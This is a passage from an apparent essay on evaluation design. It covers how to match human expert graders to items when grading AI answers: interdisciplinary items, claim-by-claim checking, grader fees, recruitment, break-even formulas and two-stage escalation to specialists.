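Each group of graders is better than the other at grading items in its own subfield, so the organizer should keep the boundary between the subfields. If both groups graded all the items about equally well, the organizer could merge them and have more graders for every item. If one group were better at grading both kinds of item, the boundary would separate strong graders from weak ones, and the strong group should grade everything it has time for.

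The test should measure false acceptances and wrong rejections separately, because a boundary between subfields can affect only one of them. When retina specialists and general ophthalmologists were scored against the specialists' own answer key, the two groups differed little in how well they detected disease but more in how well they recognized healthy eyes.

Few organizers have enough items with known answers to test every possible boundary, so it makes sense to start with broad categories and split one only when its graders turn out to differ.

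### What happens to work that crosses fields

Some items will cross subfields however sensibly the boundaries are drawn. *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?* (2022) explains that the United Kingdom's national research assessment in effect counts work as interdisciplinary if evaluating it needs expertise from several subject panels. Likewise, an item crosses subfields if judging all of it needs expertise in more than one.

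AI systems may make more mistakes on items that cross several subfields. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on questions in biology, chemistry and materials science. They averaged 38.6% on the 602 questions within one main discipline and 32.0% on the 514 that spanned several. The second group may also have been harder for other reasons, but if the pattern is general, wrong answers are more common on the items for which it is harder to find suitable graders.

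Researchers who work across fields often complain about their reviewers. In a survey reported in *Not real or too soft?* (2025), 14 participants who had done interdisciplinary software research gave examples of reviewers who lacked the necessary expertise. Reviewers from different disciplines also sometimes asked for conflicting revisions.

Funding data are consistent with these complaints. Bromham and colleagues scored 18,476 Australian grant proposals by how evenly they were spread across fields and how far apart those fields were. A project by biologists and artists would score higher than one by biochemists and geneticists. In their statistical model, the chance of funding falls from about 20% for a proposal in a single field to about 15% for the most interdisciplinary proposal. Badly matched reviewers could explain the drop, but so could weaker or less focused proposals.

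How organizers arrange the review may affect how interdisciplinary work scores. In *Conditions that do or do not disadvantage interdisciplinary research proposals*, Seeber, Vlegels and Cattaneo (2022) studied proposals to COST, a European program that funds research networks and doesn't divide reviewers into disciplinary panels. Their summary in Information Matters, *not the uglier version of anyone giving fair chances to interdisciplinary research* (2022), reports that interdisciplinary proposals scored as well as others there.

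Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, analyzed 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals. Manuscripts whose topics ranged one standard deviation more widely across disciplines were 1.2 percentage points less likely to be accepted. Those whose references ranged one standard deviation more widely were 0.9 points more likely to be accepted. Journals that their publisher classed as interdisciplinary showed no penalty for either kind of breadth.

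All of these studies measured how favorably reviewers treated interdisciplinary work, not how accurately they judged it. Reviewers at COST might be better at judging such work, or they might just be more generous to it.

### Four ways to grade an item that crosses fields

The simplest arrangement is to find one person trained in both fields. Bromham and colleagues suggest seeking reviewers with experience of research that spans several fields, and such a person is well placed to see whether the parts of an answer fit together. But if one cardiologist in 20 is also a trained statistician, a pool of 40 cardiologists will have about two, which may leave nobody to give a second opinion. Someone trained in two fields may also know each less well than a full-time specialist does.

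A panel with one member from each field is easier to assemble than a single grader who knows them all is to find. The members can discuss the item, and one can point out a fact that changes another's verdict. Majority voting is a mistake, because the others can outvote the only member who recognizes an error. Each member could instead have a veto over the part of the item in their own field. But letting one objection decide also rejects some right answers, as in the audits of Humanity's Last Exam, so a veto should come with a reason that the others can question.

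The organizer can also divide the answer into claims and send each one to a specialist in its subject. This uses scarce experts only where they are needed, and the results show which part of an answer failed. But it also makes graders more likely to reject a sound answer, since one mistaken verdict is enough, as it was under the virology test's strict scoring. More seriously, nobody may check whether the claims support the conclusion.

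In the fourth arrangement, one lead grader is responsible for the whole item and can consult specialists. This takes little of the specialists' time, but the lead grader has to know when to ask. A general cardiologist who is sure that the 35% rule applies to an LMNA carrier won't consult a specialist. Before grading starts, the organizer can reduce this risk by asking a specialist to list the features that require a consultation.

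### A clinical trial graded claim by claim

Suppose an AI system analyzes a trial of a heart failure drug, with 400 patients on the drug and 400 on a placebo, and concludes that the drug relieves breathlessness. The organizer divides its argument into four claims and sends each to a cardiologist or a statistician.

| Claim | Grader | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The trial's questionnaire is a good measure of breathlessness | Cardiologist | Right |
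| Most patients who missed the final visit had become too ill to travel | Cardiologist | Right |
| Leaving out the patients who missed the visit doesn't bias the comparison if their absence had nothing to do with their health | Statistician | Right |
| Among those who attended, 168 of 280 on the drug (60%) and 180 of 360 on the placebo (50%) improved, which is unlikely to be chance | Statistician | Right |

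Every claim is right, so the answer passes, but its conclusion doesn't follow. The statistician approved the comparison on the condition that absence was unrelated to health, and the cardiologist knew that it was related. The drug group had 120 absent patients and the placebo group had 40. If none of them improved, then 42% of all patients on the drug improved, compared with 45% on the placebo, and the apparent benefit disappears.

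Someone trained in both fields would have a good chance of catching this, and so would a panel that discussed the answer. An organizer who prefers to have claims graded separately can ask specialists to write down any condition their verdict depends on, and then send that condition to someone who can check it. Here the cardiologist would receive the statistician's condition and reply that the trial didn't meet it. One grader should also read the whole answer and judge the conclusion.

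Automatic graders have the same weakness when they check facts one at a time. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took accurate summaries of books and television episodes and had a language model retell the events in a different order, so that the new version implied false causes without inventing any events. FactScore, which splits a text into single facts and checks each one, had an area under the curve of 0.505, almost exactly chance. The model FactScore used for its checks reached 0.642 when it judged each summary as a whole. That is still poor, so reading the whole text doesn't guarantee that a grader will notice a false connection.

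Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, provide evidence that AI systems often go wrong when they combine findings. Kosmos is a system that searches the literature, analyzes data and writes scientific reports. Expert scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports:

| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% |
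| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% |

The last figure appears to be 11 of only 19 statements, so it is imprecise, but the gap is large enough that chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The overall accuracy of 79.4% doesn't show this weakness. An organizer who checked only the analyses and citations would miss the kind of statement most often wrong.

Checking every claim this way would be a lot of work, because a Kosmos report usually describes three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims in total. If there isn't time to grade them all, the organizer should have graders check every claim that combines several kinds of evidence and a sample of the rest.

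### AI evaluations that divide the expertise

In *AI Consilium*, Bokov and colleagues also had six physicians judge AI-written second opinions on a separate set of cases. Each physician had expertise in several neighboring specialties and received only cases that matched it. They judged each case from the standpoint of three specialties that the AI system had included in its own panel. It isn't clear whether three physicians judged each case or one physician sometimes covered several specialties. Three physicians would provide independent checks, but one could more easily see how the specialties' advice fits together.

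The physicians gave separate scores to a single specialist role's reasoning, that role's opinion and the panel's final conclusion, so a specialist's mistake can be told apart from one introduced when the system combined the opinions. They also rated whether the AI panel lacked any important expertise. Organizers could ask the same question about their human graders before grading begins.

In *Sci-MMR* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning from figures, an expert in biology, chemistry, computer science or physics checks each question and reference answer in their own discipline, and a senior reviewer checks them independently. The review covers all the reasoning from the evidence through the intermediate claims to the conclusion. The same arrangement could work for grading AI answers to items that cross fields, with a specialist grading each part and another grader judging whether the parts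 support the conclusion.

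## What a closer match costs and when it pays

A matched grader usually charges more than a broad-field grader. The organizer also has to find and test the specialist, wait until they are free, and sometimes pay for hours when no suitable items arrive. If nobody suitable agrees to do the work, some items go ungraded.

### What experts charge

Three papers report what their researchers paid: *CancerGUIDE* (2025), which tests whether AI systems follow cancer guidelines; *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares AI triage advice with physicians'; and *DLawBench* (2026), which tests legal consultation. Advertised rates appear in two articles about Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers: CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* and Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026)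 repeats other advertised rates from Bloomberg.

| Kind of expert | Dollars per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US board-certified oncologists | 500 | *CancerGUIDE* |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to 400 | PYMNTS |
| Experts in psychiatry | Up to 350 | CBS News |
| Dermatologists | Up to 250 | Mint |
| US physicians | 200 | *Sense and Sensitivity* |
| Condensed matter physicists | 170 | PYMNTS |
| Physicians outside the US | 125 | *Sense and Sensitivity* |
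| Generalists checking AI search results | 50 | CBS News |
| Legal experts validating results | 40–60 | *DLawBench* |

The table can't show how much more a closer match costs, because none of these sources gives a specialist's and a generalist's fee for the same work. The advertised figures are often maximums. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, Mercor offers doctors $110 to $250 an hour, and its experts in all fields average $111. Pay also depends on location. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, paid physicians about 11,000 yen (roughly $70 at 150 yen to the dollar) per case for a planned hour of writing and reviewing.

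The cost per item also depends on how long grading takes. The median comparison in the OpenEvidence study with matched graders took 127 seconds, which would cost about $11 at $300 an hour. In GDPval (Patwardhan et al.), each comparison took over an hour on average, which would cost more than $300 at the same rate.

High fees can also leave no money for second opinions. The oncologists in *CancerGUIDE* spent an average of 46.5 minutes on each of 121 patient notes, or about $390 a note and $47,000 for the whole set. Only 11 notes got a second reading, and the two oncologists chose the same treatment for about 64% of them. Second readings of the other notes would probably have found many more disagreements.

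### Finding specialists and waiting for them

Some subfields have too few people to supply enough graders at any fee. Of the 12,000 physicians emailed for the matched OpenEvidence study, 1.2% completed it. If a subspecialty has 200 eligible people and they respond at the same rate, the organizer can expect 2.4 graders. The chance of getting fewer than three is about 57%, and the chance of getting none is about 9%. For a 90% chance of at least three, the organizer would need to contact about 440 people, more than twice as many as are eligible.

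The graders in that study each rated 7.8 pairs of answers to OpenEvidence users' questions on average. At that rate, two or three specialists would produce about 19 ratings, enough for three ratings on each of six items. Personal invitations may recruit more graders than mass emails. First Proof found three referees for every problem, although it took several rounds of invitations.

The organizer then has to test the people who agree. Grading a test set of 40 wrong answers and 10 right ones, at 15 minutes each, takes 12.5 hours and costs $3,750 at $300 an hour. That adds $7.50 per item if the specialist goes on to grade 500 items, but $150 if the subfield has only 25. The organizer has to test a broad-field grader too, but can usually spread the cost over many more items.

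Experts with other jobs also take longer to finish. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing criteria for judging AI-written medical documentation, or about 46 hours each at two hours a week. Working full time, they could have finished in a little over a week, although the project may not have had enough work ready for them to do so.

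There is less evidence on how long recruitment takes. According to *Data Science Specialist at micro1, $150–$350/hr*, a page on the job board AITraining.jobs, half of all law, medicine and finance listings come down within 29.8 days. This is a rough guide at best, because a company can remove a listing without hiring anyone. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's chief executive told Fast Company that AI developers want three to four times as many experts as his company can supply. He has an interest in making experts sound scarce, but the fees suggest that many are scarce.

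Delay matters because AI systems change quickly. Feng and colleagues point out that the cost of collecting new expert ratings after each update makes it hard to keep an expert evaluation current. If a specialist takes three months, the grades may describe a version that few people still use.

Keeping specialists available avoids some of the delay but means paying for idle time. If an organizer reserves ten hours of a specialist's week at $300 an hour and only four hours' worth of suitable items arrive, each hour of grading costs $750. If the organizer pays only for completed items, the specialist may take steadier work elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that some of Mercor's contractors work 40 hours a week or more on projects that last weeks or months. An evaluation with 25 items in a subfield can't offer that much work.

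Leaving items ungraded can distort the result. Suppose a system is right on 85% of common items and 50% of rare ones, and a tenth of the items are rare. Its true score is 81.5%, but if the organizer drops the rare items for lack of specialists, its measured score is 85%.

Using a broad-field grader and saying so is often better than seeking a closer match. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), which tests a system that writes literature reviews, had three AI researchers judge reviews on 30 topics, nine of them outside computer science. The paper states that the evaluators were not specialists in every topic and did not have to verify every technical claim. Readers therefore know to treat the grades mainly as judgments of the writing, organization, completeness and use of literature.

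### The break-even rule

A closer match is worth paying for when

gain in accuracy × loss from a wrong verdict > extra fee

Suppose, for illustration, that a matched grader is right 90% of the time and charges $300 an item, while a broad-field grader is right 75% of the time and charges $100. The matched grader prevents an average of 0.15 wrong verdicts per item for an extra $200, so the closer match is worth the money only if a wrong verdict costs more than $200/0.15, or about $1,333. If testing the matched grader adds $150 per item, that threshold rises to about $2,333.

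The loss is hard to estimate, but an organizer only has to decide whether it is clearly above or below the threshold. If a hospital will use the verdict to decide whether an AI system can advise patients about defibrillators, the loss could be far above $1,333. If the verdict is one of 500 in a benchmark score, a single mistake changes the score by 0.2 percentage points and the loss may be almost nothing, though it is larger if the grader repeats the mistake on every similar item.

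The simple rule treats all wrong verdicts alike. If passing a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, the expected saving per item is

saving = r(s₂ − s₁)·R + (1 − r)(t₂ − t₁)·W

As before, r is the share of right answers, s is a grader's chance of passing a right answer, and t is a grader's chance of rejecting a wrong one. The subscript 1 stands for the broad-field grader and 2 for the matched one. R is the loss from rejecting a right answer, and W is the loss from passing a wrong one.

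Suppose both graders have s = 0.9, but t is 0.6 for the broad-field grader and 0.9 for the matched one. If the system is right 60% of the time, the extra $200 pays off when W exceeds about $1,667. If it is right 95% of the time, W has to exceed about $13,333, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch. Sending every item to a specialist therefore becomes harder to justify as systems improve, unless the remaining errors are especially harmful.

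The organizer could also spend the $300 on three broad-field graders. If they make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. Five would be right almost 90% of the time but cost $500, so the specialist is the cheaper way to reach 90% at these prices. The specialist's advantage is larger when the broad-field graders share a misconception, as with the 35% rule, because adding more of them then helps little. It is smaller when specialists and generalists perform almost equally well, as they did at detecting retinal disease.

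### Sending only some items to a specialist

An organizer can have a broad-field grader judge every item and send some of them to a specialist. If the first grader costs $100 an item, the specialist costs $300, and 30% of items go to the specialist, the average cost is $100 + 0.3 × $300 = $190 an item.

The accuracy depends on which items the first grader passes on. Out of 100 items, that grader gets 25 wrong. Suppose the 30 items passed on contain 60% of these errors, or 15. The other 10 are among the 70 items the first grader keeps. The specialist gets 10% of the 30 items wrong, which adds 3 errors, so the total is 13 and the accuracy is 0.87. If the 30 items are chosen at random, they contain only 7.5 of the errors on average, so the total is 20.5 and the accuracy is about 0.80.

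| Arrangement | Cost per item | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Broad-field grader only | $100 | 0.75 |
| Two stages, 30% passed on at random | $190 | 0.80 |
| Two stages, with 60% of errors passed on | $190 | 0.87 |
| Matched grader only | $300 | 0.90 |

With good selection, the two-stage arrangement gets 80% of the possible gain in accuracy for 45% of the extra cost. It is the best choice when the loss from a wrong verdict is between $750 and about $3,667. Below that range, the broad-field grader alone is enough, and above it, every item should go straight to the specialist.

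Passing items on at random is never worthwhile at these prices, because the organizer pays both graders for each item passed on. For the same $190, the organizer could send a random 45% of items directly to the specialist and the rest to the broad-field grader, with an accuracy of about 0.82. Passing on 30% of items beats that only if those items contain more than 39% of the first grader's errors.

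The most important assumption is that the specialist is as accurate on the items the first grader passes on as on the others. Those items will tend to be hard, and they may be hard for the specialist too. If the specialist is right on only 75% of them, overall accuracy falls from 0.87 to 0.825. The two-stage arrangement is then the best choice only for losses between $1,200 and about $1,467, assuming the specialist would still average 0.90 across all items.

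The calculation also assumes that the specialist judges the item without seeing the first verdict, that the specialist's verdict replaces it, and that neither grader charges more for difficult items.

Research on AI systems offers a rule for how many items to pass on. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) analyzes systems in which a cheap model can send questions to a more expensive one. The best cutoff is the point where the expected gain from the second model equals the cost of using it. In the grading example, the first $100 is already spent, so an item should go to the specialist if the expected gain in accuracy times the loss exceeds $300. With a loss of $3,000, the gain must be more than 10 percentage points. If the specialist would be right 90% of the time, the first grader should pass on items they have less than an 80% chance of getting right.

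But graders don't know this chance, so they will keep items on which they are confidently wrong. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found that AI models' confidence helped rank their labels on most tasks, but even the confident labels weren't accurate enough to keep without checking. People's confidence was also a weak guide in the studies of research ideas. The first grader should therefore also send on any item with features from a specialist's list, as a lead grader would.

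A pilot can show whether the selection works. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), another study of AI models, compares each method of selection with a random selection of the same size. An organizer could give the first grader 100 items with known answers and count how many of the grader's errors are among the 30 items passed to the specialist. If the grader made 25 errors, a random 30 items would contain about 7 or 8 of them, so 15 would be a good result. Once the project starts, the specialist should also grade a small random sample of the items the first grader kept.

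### Which items deserve a specialist first

Specialists are most useful for items where a wrong answer looks right to other experts, like the LMNA answer or ChatGPT's failed proof about the heat equation. Items on recent or local practice also deserve priority, because a broad-field grader may not know that a guideline changed last year or that hospitals in the patient's country use a different drug. A third priority is items where passing a wrong answer has serious consequences, because preventing them may justify the specialist's fee even if the gain in accuracy is small.

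Items with checkable answers rarely need a specialist. Anyone with the right software can test whether a program runs or a number solves an equation. Broad-field graders can also usually handle items with a reliable answer key or explicit criteria. The clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* took an average of 17.7 minutes for each accepted set of criteria. At that pace, a specialist paid $300 an hour could write a set for about $90. If broad-field graders then used it to judge ten systems' answers for $100 each, the total would be $1,090, compared with $3,000 for having the specialist grade all ten.

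Criteria work less well when the possible mistakes are hard to foresee. Feng and colleagues object that using criteria means assuming in advance what makes an answer good. A specialist who didn't foresee an error won't have written a criterion for it, and a broad-field grader may miss the error without one.

Sometimes an evaluation can use answers that specialists have already given. *PhysicianBench* (2026) built its tasks from real consultations in which a subspecialist had answered another doctor's question. Eleven clinicians, mostly in internal medicine, then checked that each task and its scoring criteria reflected the subspecialist's answer. Checking this takes less specialized knowledge than writing the answer, but these clinicians could still miss a mistake in it.

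A specialist can even be the wrong choice for judging some qualities. Feng and colleagues warn that matching by specialty may improve judgments of accuracy but worsen those of clinical utility. If a family doctor will use the answer, another family doctor may be a better judge of whether it is useful.

### When the same few people grade everything

In a narrow subfield, an organizer may have to use the same two or three specialists for every evaluation, so their individual habits have a large effect on the results. Suppose some specialists are stricter than others, and the scores they report for the same system have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The average of 16 specialists' scores then has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the average of two has one of 5.7. Grading more items doesn't reduce this variation, because each specialist applies the same strictness to every item.

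Having the same people grade every system makes comparisons fairer, but a specialist who is mistaken about a treatment will still favor systems whose answers contain the same mistake, and will do so each time they grade.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists each rated all 360 AI responses on eight factors after a 90-minute practice session. The study attributes their remaining disagreements to different professional frameworks, not to misunderstood instructions. If only one psychiatrist had rated the responses, one framework would have determined all 360 sets of grades, with no disagreement to reveal it.

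A small pool of specialists also makes it hard to keep jobs separate. *ResidencyRL* (2026), a study of training AI systems in simulated clinics, used different groups of clinicians to write its oncology cases, set the correct answers and review them. A subspecialist in the relevant cancer helped set each answer. With only two or three specialists available, one might have to both set the answer key and grade against it, so nobody else would probably catch a mistake in the key.

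The same specialist may even have helped train the system. CBS News reports that job postings for AI training usually don't name the developer and that the workers sign nondisclosure agreements. A specialist who taught a system a mistaken rule would probably accept answers that follow it, and might not be free to tell the organizer about the earlier work. Abouzaid and colleagues explain that First Proof reduced this risk among the people who wrote its problems by having them agree not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. Organizers could ask the same of graders, but this would shrink the pool further.

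Finally, graders in a small field are easy to identify. *PhysicianBench* names the institution where its 11 clinicians were recruited and lists each one's department and years of experience. Only one is in psychiatry and one in cardiology, so colleagues could probably guess who they are. The First Proof referee who complained about a missing citation was identifiable from the review alone. Graders who expect colleagues to recognize them may soften a verdict that contradicts a senior researcher in their field.

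Readers still need to know how well the graders' expertise matched the items. An organizer can report that three specialists in inherited heart disease graded the LMNA items, but leave out their hospitals and each person's years of experience. The organizer should also remove remarks that could identify a grader from published comments, and avoid labels that show which verdicts came from the same person. If a field has only three specialists, these steps may not hide who they are, and the organizer should tell them so before they agree to take part.
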